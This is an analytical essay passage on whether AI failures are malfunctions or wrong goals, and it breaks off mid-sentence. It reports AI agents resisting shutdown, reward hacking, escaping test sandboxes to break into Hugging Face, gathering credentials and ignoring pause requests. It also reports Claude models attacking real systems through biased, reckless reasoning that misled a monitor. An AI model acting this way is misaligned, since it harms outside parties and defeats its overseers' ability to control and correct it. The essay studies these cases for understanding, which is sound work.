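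Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined this set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked, and found that the model treated finishing the problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

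This is good evidence against the idea that these models resisted because they feared death, since a creature afraid of death wouldn't stop resisting because someone had clarified its priorities. It also supports Boudry's view that engineers can make a machine's goals conditional.

But Omohundro's chess robot wasn't afraid of death either. It disabled its off switch because it couldn't play chess while it was off, and Gemini's reasoning about the maths problems was much the same. The people giving the instructions wanted the model to accept a shutdown but hadn't made clear that this mattered more than the maths, which is the kind of mistake Wiener warned about. A clear instruction fixed it in one setting with three models, but the experiment can't show that people will always notice which priorities they have left unclear, or that a more capable model with a firmly established goal of its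 own would accept a shutdown as readily.

Clearer wording doesn't always work either. METR's *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* tested several prompts on a task that models could win by cheating. Telling the models not to cheat produced the most runs in which they didn't try to. But when they did try, they acted more decisively and succeeded more often than under some of the other prompts. If unclear instructions were the whole explanation, a plain request not to cheat should have stopped the attempts.

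### Incompetence that comes from a wrong objective

Many failures are both breakdowns and the result of a wrong goal. *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may have been unable to aim. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, and the child was wearing one. A news report might call both a malfunction. Better aim would make the drone safer in the first case, but in the second it would help the drone hit more civilians wearing hats.

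The same essay argues that language models often invent facts for a similar reason. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly can expect 0.2 points from a guess and 0 from "I don't know", so training on that score teaches it to guess. If the test deducted half a point for each wrong answer, a guess would be worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 points on average, and "I don't know" would score better. An invented fact looks like incompetence to the user, but the model is doing what the scoring trained it to do.

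Shah and colleagues found an odder case in Gopher, a large language model. They gave it ten example conversations in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns before working out a sum. They then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns. Gopher asked, "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, and gave the right answer once the user told it that 6 was 6. It seems to have learned from the examples to ask at least one question before answering.

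In 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. Anyone who saw this during unrelated work would have assumed that something had broken. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had built a scoring system to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to text with mischievous creatures in it. Models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of that text to train further models.

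One reader of the essay about the drone asked why, on this view, every software bug wouldn't count as misalignment. The reader thought the word had been useful because it named a new kind of risk, in which a machine behaves as though it were actively hostile. The complaint is fair, because if the concerned side counts every disappointing result as misalignment, it will find plenty of evidence, but most of it will have little to do with catastrophe. The opposite confusion also occurs. *Your AIs don't do what you want* warns about misalignment but calls reward hacking by AI agents "malfunctions".

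The two sides sometimes claim the same kind of failure as an example of their own view. Raji and colleagues list Epic's sepsis tool, which did well in the company's tests and badly in hospitals, among the products that don't work. Rogero lists a very similar failure as reward hacking. Researchers trained a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and it learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. It scored well on those scans and much worse on unfamiliar ones. Doctors at a new hospital would be right to say that it didn't work, but making it better at what it had learned would only have made it better at recognising hospitals.

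## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: rogue agents, obedient tools or a careless company

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face, to get a better score. When a language model cheats on a programming test, the damage is usually confined to the test. Commentators soon cited the break-in as proof that AI rebels, that it only follows orders, or that OpenAI was careless.

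### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises in which an agent must attack faulty software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had lowered its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. It ran the agents in environments that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and from one another.

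Some agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and on 21 July OpenAI said the intruders were its own agents. According to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Hugging Face at first reported that it had found no sign of changes to its public models, but that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets.

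The trouble began with exercises that the agents couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some of these may have no known solution. The 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in the messages they left for one another.

Most of the agents had already got the right answers by cheating. They believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers, and many kept working on the break-in for that reason. But OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

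Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they expected it to help with cheating and were generally inclined to help one another. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part.

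Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agents malfunctioned by the program standard. The test environment, which OpenAI had built to keep agents in, failed to do its job. Similarly, when the tic-tac-toe program won by crashing its opponent, the opponent was what malfunctioned.

The objective standard gives a mixed result. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. The training had rewarded this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to cheat in the hacking test. But cheating brought no reward in July, much as running to the right brought the CoinRun agent none once the coin had moved.

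The goal standard is easier to apply. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill accurately, using agents that stayed where it had put them. The score didn't depend on how an agent got its answer, so it poorly reflected what OpenAI wanted.

### Two meanings of "rogue"

The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) ran under the line "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own". Newport (2026) collects other examples in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?*, including an Associated Press story joking that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, had warned us. In these stories, "rogue" suggests a machine with a will of its own.

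Other writers used "rogue" in a much less dramatic sense. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents reached Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" fits if it describes behaviour that went far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means that the model developed malicious goals.

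The evidence supports the second meaning and gives almost no support to the first. The agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, whereas rebellious agents would presumably have pursued some other goal.

Because "rogue" has two meanings, people who agree about the facts can appear to contradict each other. In July, for example, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, in which Sherman (2026) wrote that two of OpenAI's models "had gone rogue". Seven weeks later, it published an analysis arguing that human decisions, not rogue AI, had breached Hugging Face.

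In an explainer, The Indian Express (2026) described the incident as closer to an alignment failure than a capability failure, because the systems had used the skill OpenAI was testing in a way their developers didn't intend. Under a later heading, it asked whether the agent had gone rogue and answered "Not necessarily". The two statements are consistent, but the second is probably more reassuring to someone who hasn't read the first.

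### "It was asked to do something, and it did it"

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker. In his view, the agent solved the problem by cheating.

Woodward offered this as reassurance, and critics of AI risk can find it comforting, since a system that does as it is asked has no secret ambitions. But it is very close to what proponents of AI risk fear, which is a capable system that pursues what people asked for by means they never thought to forbid. Woodward's sentence also describes Wiener's bottle factory, Russell's coffee robot and the machine that won its war games by sacrificing every city.

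A critic quoted in Common Dreams complained that words such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" stop people from distinguishing "autonomy" from "faulty reward functions". Bostrom or Russell could have made the same complaint, because a faulty reward function is a misspecified objective, and people who warn about AI have been writing about those since 1960.

Woodward's sentence is also not quite true. Hobbhahn replied that breaking into someone else's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the software in the exercises, and one agent wrote in its reasoning that its instructions covered attacking that software and that Hugging Face was external. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, and as dangerous actions "that no human directed". Woodward partly concedes this when he calls the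 agent's actions cheating, because someone who cheats in an exam hasn't simply done what the examiner asked.

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "told", which can refer to the agents' instructions, their score or their training. OpenAI instructed the agents to solve the exercises, and they did something else. If the score counts as what they were told to achieve, they were trying to achieve it but misunderstood how it worked. If training counts as telling, OpenAI had to some extent taught them to cheat, although it hadn't meant to.

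In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio complains that OpenAI gave the models a task with no answer and no way to quit. Suppose, for example, that a solved exercise earns 1 point and giving up earns nothing. If an agent cares only about its score and has correctly worked out that its exercise is impossible, it will cheat even with a 2% chance of success, because cheating then earns 0.02 points on average and honest work earns 0. If the test gave 0.1 points for correctly reporting that an exercise is impossible, the same agent would do better to report it and stop. ExploitGym's actual scoring may have worked differently.

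Salvaggio, one of the more careful critics of the "rogue" story, accepts that nobody told the models to hack Hugging Face. He argues that people who optimise a model to find security flaws should expect it to find them, and should prepare for that. This is a version of the wrong-goal argument that blames the people who set the goal. He and people concerned about AI risk disagree mainly about vocabulary, and about whether to describe what the models did as reasoning.

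In his Platformer column *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton answers a reader who said that the models had only done what they were programmed to do. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replies that developers trained the models to achieve objectives, which they are going to greater and greater lengths to do, and that nobody programmed them to break into a company. Wiener had nearly the same argument with Samuel, who held that nothing comes out of a machine that hasn't gone in. Samuel is still right in one sense, since the training, the impossible exercises and the badly sealed environment all came from OpenAI, but nobody there put in an intention to attack Hugging Face.

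### Unpredictable output

Newport, a computer scientist, gives a different account, in which a language model only produces text and a separate control program acts on it. In July the model produced what he calls a "quirky (but rational)" plan for achieving its given goal, and the control program carried it out. Such systems are built to break through restrictions and into servers in this test, so he sees no rogue agent and no surprising new ability. He thinks the real issue was OpenAI's "sloppiness". He cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been training its models more aggressively to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings about a "breakaway hacking incident".

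Newport is right that malice isn't needed to explain the incident. But a rational plan that reaches the given goal in a way nobody wanted can fairly be called a wrong-goal failure. He remarks that plans made by language models are often "misaligned with our intentions", and treats this as an ordinary fact about the technology. It may well be, and people who worry about AI risk agree that it is, but they expect it to matter more as the plans get better.

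His word "unpredictable" suggests that the models went wrong roughly at random. By the objective standard, that would make the intrusion a problem of reliability, like a bottling machine that sometimes pours too much. But random faults should be scattered. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 5% chance of joining an attack, about 60 would have joined. About 700 did, and they kept at it for days. In Hägele and colleagues' terms, this looks more like bias than variance.

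The agents weren't independent. They were reading one another's messages, and Salvaggio points out that "1,200 agents" mostly means one model run 1,200 times, so the copies might catch a mistake or all repeat it. He means this to make the swarm less frightening, and it does refute the idea that 1,200 separate minds conspired. But a mistake that every copy shares is harder to guard against than one that most copies would catch. Newport was writing in July, a month before OpenAI published most of these details.

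### How close it came to a takeover

Some people thought the incident was far more serious than cheating. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, who wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that future swarms would cover their tracks better and that people might not get another warning as clear.

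One finding gives her some support. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own exercises and began gathering access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted instrumental goals of this kind, and the agents needed no survival instinct to pursue them. Until 2026, most of the evidence for such behaviour came from simple games and staged dilemmas.

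But it is hard to know what her 50% measures. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the agents didn't copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure, so they kept running on computers the company controlled. They also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to pause. Carlsmith thought an accident could become a permanent loss of control if the system resisted correction, but OpenAI was able to shut these agents down once it understood what was happening. The goal of beating a scoring program is also very different from the goal of running the world, although an agent that was good enough at getting what it needed to beat the program might do a lot of harm in the process.

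Others took comfort from the limited damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares them to a patient who learns they have early-stage cancer and decides it can't be so bad because the first symptom is a mild cough. The analogy is good but limited. Doctors know from other patients that cancer gets worse, but nobody can tell from a single break-in whether later ones will be worse. To argue that they will, the column relies on separate evidence that AI models keep improving.

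### The accountability objection

Another group of critics considers the debate over what the agents were doing a distraction. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling agents "misaligned" or "rogue". They argue that a model's output results from people's decisions, and that starting an investigation from the model's behaviour risks "building the company's defense for it". They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional safeguard failures for which a company can be held to account.

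The chronology they put together is damaging to OpenAI. It covers 64 days.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, as well as forbidden internet access, but didn't shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI made partial repairs and resumed the tests |
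| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shut down the research models, and found the last running copy on 29 July |

None of this depends on any theory about a language model's goals. A chemical company that had received three warnings about a leaking tank would be in a similar position.

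Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who now works at the AI Now Institute, makes the same objection more bluntly. She says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that OpenAI finds it convenient to talk as if its models had autonomy or intent because this both absolves the company and advertises its products. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that the breach shows that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

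The suspicion is reasonable, since companies choose their words carefully. It is much less plausible that the whole affair was a marketing stunt. Platformer points out that OpenAI lost control of its models, didn't notice for days, and had law enforcement become involved. According to Astral Codex Ten, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company paused training afterwards, which would be an expensive way to get publicity. Nguyen and colleagues report that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were making inquiries.

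Some versions of the accountability objection go further than the evidence does. Townhall, a conservative website, summarises the Bulletin's September analysis as finding that the incident was chiefly a human failure and not proof that AI is inherently uncontrollable. That conclusion is defensible, but Townhall adds that engineers watched the model exploit weaknesses and let the experiment continue "in order to see what it could do". OpenAI staff did see earlier warning signs and carry on. By the company's account, though, the people who handled the July alert didn't know how much the agents were communicating, and nobody connected OpenAI's models to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that version of events, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the company's response.

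In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) also cites the Bulletin's analysis and writes that the agents were coordinating "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI trains some models to work together and thinks the behaviour came from that training, but it had meant these agents to work alone. Higgins also reasons that since restrictions were in place, either the agents had permission to reach Hugging Face or the restrictions were badly designed. The restrictions were surely badly designed, but that doesn't mean the agents were supposed to break in.

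Townhall attributes the incident to human judgment rather than to "artificial intelligence spontaneously developing malicious intent". It doesn't consider a third possibility, that a capable system had the wrong goal. Samuel left out the same possibility in 1960.

### Why both causes can be real

Salvaggio describes the models as less "rogue" than "off leash", which is a useful metaphor. Suppose a man lets his dog off its leash in a busy park after three people have warned him not to, and the dog bites a child. The man is to blame, but the dog is also prone to biting, since most dogs in the park were off the leash too and didn't bite anyone. If the man defends himself by saying the dog is vicious, he makes his case worse, because he trained it and had been warned.

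Likewise, calling OpenAI's agents misaligned doesn't shift the blame to them. Under the goal standard, the mistake belongs to whoever chose the objective, and a company that rewarded cheating in training, even by accident, is responsible for a good part of what followed. Nguyen and colleagues are right that people often misuse the word, as though nobody had caused the misalignment.

The intrusion happened because the agents tried to get out, the environment let them, and nobody could stop them in time. If any of these conditions had been missing, Hugging Face would have been safe. So it makes little sense to ask whether the cause was human negligence or a wrong goal, because blaming one doesn't reduce the blame on the other.

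Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it. Newport also reports that OpenAI's staff were unsurprised, but he takes this as evidence of carelessness, while Toner sees an unsolved technical problem. Both can be right, because developers who don't know how to train a model to stay within its limits have all the more reason to build those limits well.

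The distinction still matters for deciding what to fix. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have cut its test environment off from the rest of the world completely. That is good advice for a test, but it is much less help with an agent that a customer has bought to book flights and make payments, because such an agent is useless without a connection. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that the agents couldn't be controlled. They may be right about an isolated test environment, but an inquiry into management's decisions alone would not show how the same model behaves when it is deliberately given access to the outside world.

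### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had a chance to study this question in its own models. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, and it later found a fourth. An outside partner had built the tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

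At first, Anthropic mostly blamed this mistake. Forkast quotes its July description of the events as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) TechSpot reports that the company did concede its models were not "perfectly aligned". But its main explanation was that Claude had attacked real companies because it thought they were part of the exercise. If so, Claude made an honest mistake, and the remedy was to fix the connection.

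In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and withdrew that reading. The company had relied too much on Claude's written reasoning, in which the model kept repeating that everything was simulated. It now concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they were reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

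The researchers had a good way to tell a mistake from something worse, which was to go back to points in the records, change the evidence given to the model and run it again. A model that has only misunderstood its situation should stop the behaviour when the situation becomes clearer. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had used much the same method when they clarified the instructions in Palisade's shutdown test.

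Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often, which suggests that misunderstanding was a large part of the problem. An internal research model stopped when it realised its surroundings were real, but it carried on in most of the repeat runs, so this may have been luck. Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying. Clearer signs that it was on the real internet made it more likely to admit that it might do harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

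The environment failed the program standard because it didn't provide the isolation it was designed to provide. The models also failed, in a way that fixing the isolation wouldn't correct. Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the isolation had worked, but it also says that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail.

Its follow-up tests allow a rough comparison of the two causes. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by breaking the rules, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, about 30% of the time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 such exercises and accidentally leaves either 50 or 10 of them connected to the internet (these exercise figures are invented).

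| Model | Harmful runs if 50 are connected | Harmful runs if 10 are connected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 40 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 | 15 | 3 |

More careful engineering and a better model each reduce the harm, with or without the other. The real rates could be quite different, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated.

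Anthropic's incidents were milder than OpenAI's in some respects. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. Claude's behavior was also easier to excuse, since its instructions were false and didn't specify which systems it could attack. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently. It also couldn't find a single root cause in training, while OpenAI had at least found a training run in which cheating increased.

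Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness, on the records of the three main incidents. They caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real persuaded the monitor as well. A separate set of monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

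On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. No faulty connection was to blame in this case, since the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Customers do the same when they set an agent to work online.

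## How to state each side fairly

People who agreed about what happened at Hugging Face still contradicted one another, because they meant different things by "rogue" and "told". Clearer language could settle most disagreements of that kind, but the wider dispute over AI risk does not seem to be only about words. Studies of it suggest that better explanations can help newcomers but do much less for people who have already argued about the subject at length.

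### How much of the dispute is misunderstanding

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field mainly contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% of all those contacted replied. Field asked respondents how well they knew eight technical terms, four of them from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

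Many respondents didn't know the safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The survey's abstract says that only 21% had "heard of" it, which understates how many had.) Even for the AI alignment problem, 33% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

The answers also fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People in the first cluster tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to know fewer safety terms. One such term is "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents unfamiliar with it, 41% agreed that "we can always just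 turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 15% of those familiar with it.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The evidence is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

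People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that "self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge" in advanced AI, although most didn't know the technical name for a very similar prediction. But drives that emerge spontaneously sound more like a rebellion than like Omohundro's chess robot, and the survey can't show which of these the respondents had in mind.

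Field also asked each person to read one of four short texts, chosen at random. One came from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* and was about the fear of AI with the wrong goal. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts changed people's views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

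A live event seems to have had more effect on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk and then answered Kestin's objections for about 35 minutes. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

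The people surveyed had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was also one of the researchers. The survey can't distinguish a newcomer who had dropped a misunderstanding from one who had heard a persuasive speaker. It also gives Field's explanation little support, because people who knew more about the subject didn't arrive with noticeably different estimates from those who knew less.

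A better test is to make each side understand the other and see whether they still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and, every two weeks, held a video call with someone from the other side in which each had to summarise the other's view.

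The two groups gave these median forecasts, where "existential catastrophe" means extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first estimate) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimate) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
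| By 2100, AI beats people at mental work in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The gap on the main question shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9. Even that overstates the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to governments and the public starting to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

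At the end of the study, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had said for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore doubt that the disagreement was mainly due to misunderstanding, though they allow that a deeper understanding might take longer. The participants differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

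Some confusion remained after the two months. One sceptic still wrote that it was "just as possible/probable that AI becomes benevolent as it does malevolent", as if the question were about the machine's character. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also noticed that the sceptics' summaries left out the concerned side's argument that survival, like extinction, requires many things to go right.

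Experts often argue at length without either side changing its mind, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about research they had done jointly with their opponents. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said that they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to compare what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI. They compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each pairing an optimist with a pessimist, and judged the two conclusions incompatible in 82% of the pairs. The figure was 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships.

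Koçak and colleagues traced the disagreements about existential risk to their roots and found that 40% concerned what causes what, 26% concerned forecasts, and only about 4% concerned definitions. So the guests usually disagreed about more than the meaning of words. But two people can reach opposite conclusions without answering each other's arguments. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Some of the optimists argued that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed rather than evolved. That isn't a reply to the pessimists, since a designed machine can still have a badly chosen goal.

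### Official meanings of "malfunction"

A newcomer who turns to official documents will find both kinds of failure under one heading. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The part on malfunctions has two sections, "Reliability challenges" and "Loss of control", so a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is in the same category as an AI system that nobody can stop.

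This has some logic. Malicious use covers harm that somebody intends, and systemic risks cover effects on society as a whole, such as unemployment. "Malfunctions" can then cover any harm a system does that nobody wanted. In that broad sense, even Wiener's bottle factory malfunctioned, although every part of it worked as designed.

Most readers know the word "malfunction" in its narrower sense. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarised the category for its members as risks from "failures of AI systems", such as made-up information and faulty code, and then mentioned loss of control as another risk of the same type. Someone who read only that summary could reasonably conclude that more reliable software would prevent loss of control too.

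The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separated cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control from "passive" cases in which they don't. It then divided the active cases by whether anyone had designed or instructed the systems to do so. The word "malfunction" tends to hide this distinction, because a system that undermined human control on its owner's instructions would be working as intended, even if the intended result was terrible.

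Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) come closer to separating the two problems in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They expect a loss of control to start with either a malfunction that is misalignment or a "pure malfunction" that isn't. They have good reason to distinguish these, because a well-aligned system could still break down at a bad moment even if researchers solved alignment completely. But they call both malfunctions. In the strict sense, misalignment is sometimes a malfunction, as with the CoinRun system that ran past the coin, and sometimes not, as with the bottle factory.

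They also quote a bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which defines loss of control to include systems that act against their programming, pursue goals people did not intend, or resist being shut down. The first kind of system fails the program standard, while the second may fail only the goal standard. A broad definition can make sense in law, because officials may have to respond to an emergency before anyone knows its cause, but it is much less useful to the engineers who then have to find that cause.

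The phrase "loss of control" also has misleading associations. Stix and colleagues found that people in aviation use it for an aircraft that departs from its intended flight path, and people in the car industry use it for a vehicle that veers away from where the driver is steering. Unlike a skidding car, which isn't trying to get anywhere, an AI system outside human control might be heading steadily toward its goal.

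Official language can make the difference clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has one section on "defining the system's purpose" and another on "assessing if the system works as specified", which engineers call verification. The bottle factory would have passed verification, and only the work of defining its purpose would have given anyone a reason to question the owner's target.

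### A method for restating a position

Anyone who wants to describe one of these positions, or an incident that people are arguing about, can avoid most of the confusion in four steps:

1. Name the standard that the system fails. "The AI failed" could mean that it departed from its program, scored badly on its objective, or scored well on an objective that its makers got wrong.
2. Say whether anyone is claiming malice. Most proponents of AI risk aren't, so a reply that denies malice needs to name the person who asserted it.
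3. Separate cause from blame. To say that an agent broke into a company's systems in order to cheat on a test is to explain what it did. Whether its developer should have stopped the test earlier is another question, and answering one doesn't answer the other.
4. Write a sentence that the person who holds the view would accept. If it isn't possible to ask them, compare the sentence with what they have written.

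A popular article in Business Today shows how the first two steps help. One heading, "What if AI decides humans are the problem?", suggests a machine passing judgment on its makers. The text below it explains that researchers are not necessarily worried about hatred, and that a system might treat people as an obstacle to its assigned task. A heading that matched the text might be "What if people get in the way of an AI's goal?"

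The fourth step is the hardest, partly because a label can hide what someone believes. Several of the "sceptics" in the forecasting project said they were worried about AI. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policies should be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. It would be wrong to say that these people think AI is safe just because they think an AI catastrophe this century is unlikely.

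Dates matter as much as probabilities. The two groups in that project were 20 percentage points apart on the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, but only 10 points apart on the probability of severe harm over the next thousand years. A critic who says "AI won't wipe us out" may mean that it won't do so in the next 20 years, or that it never will.

It also helps to state each step of a long argument separately. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an initial failure, its spread, the collapse of safeguards and the loss of any chance of recovery each need their own explanation. A critic may accept that an initial failure could happen but reject the claim that recovery would become impossible. If a writer reports only that this critic "denies AI risk", proponents will probably respond with more examples of initial failures, which the critic already accepts.

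### Five positions in terms their holders could accept

The following paragraph states the concerned side's position:

> Companies are trying to build AI systems that plan better than people do and act with little supervision. Nobody can write down everything people care about, and nobody can yet be sure that training will give a system the goal its developers intended. A very capable system might therefore pursue the wrong goal effectively. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so the system might try to secure them and resist correction. It could do all this without malfunctioning or hating anyone. If the system were powerful enough, people might not get a chance to learn from the mistake.

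Carlsmith could probably accept this paragraph, but Yudkowsky and Soares would want stronger words than "might". It leaves out paperclips and coffee robots because such examples tend to start arguments about the examples themselves.

Many proponents think that a catastrophe is fairly likely, and they would object to a summary that made their case depend on a tiny probability. Some do rely on severity, but the case for concern isn't that people should worry about any disaster, however improbable, if it would be bad enough. The sceptics in the forecasting project were much more likely than the concerned participants to list something like that among the best arguments for concern.

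The objection that machines do not rebel might read:

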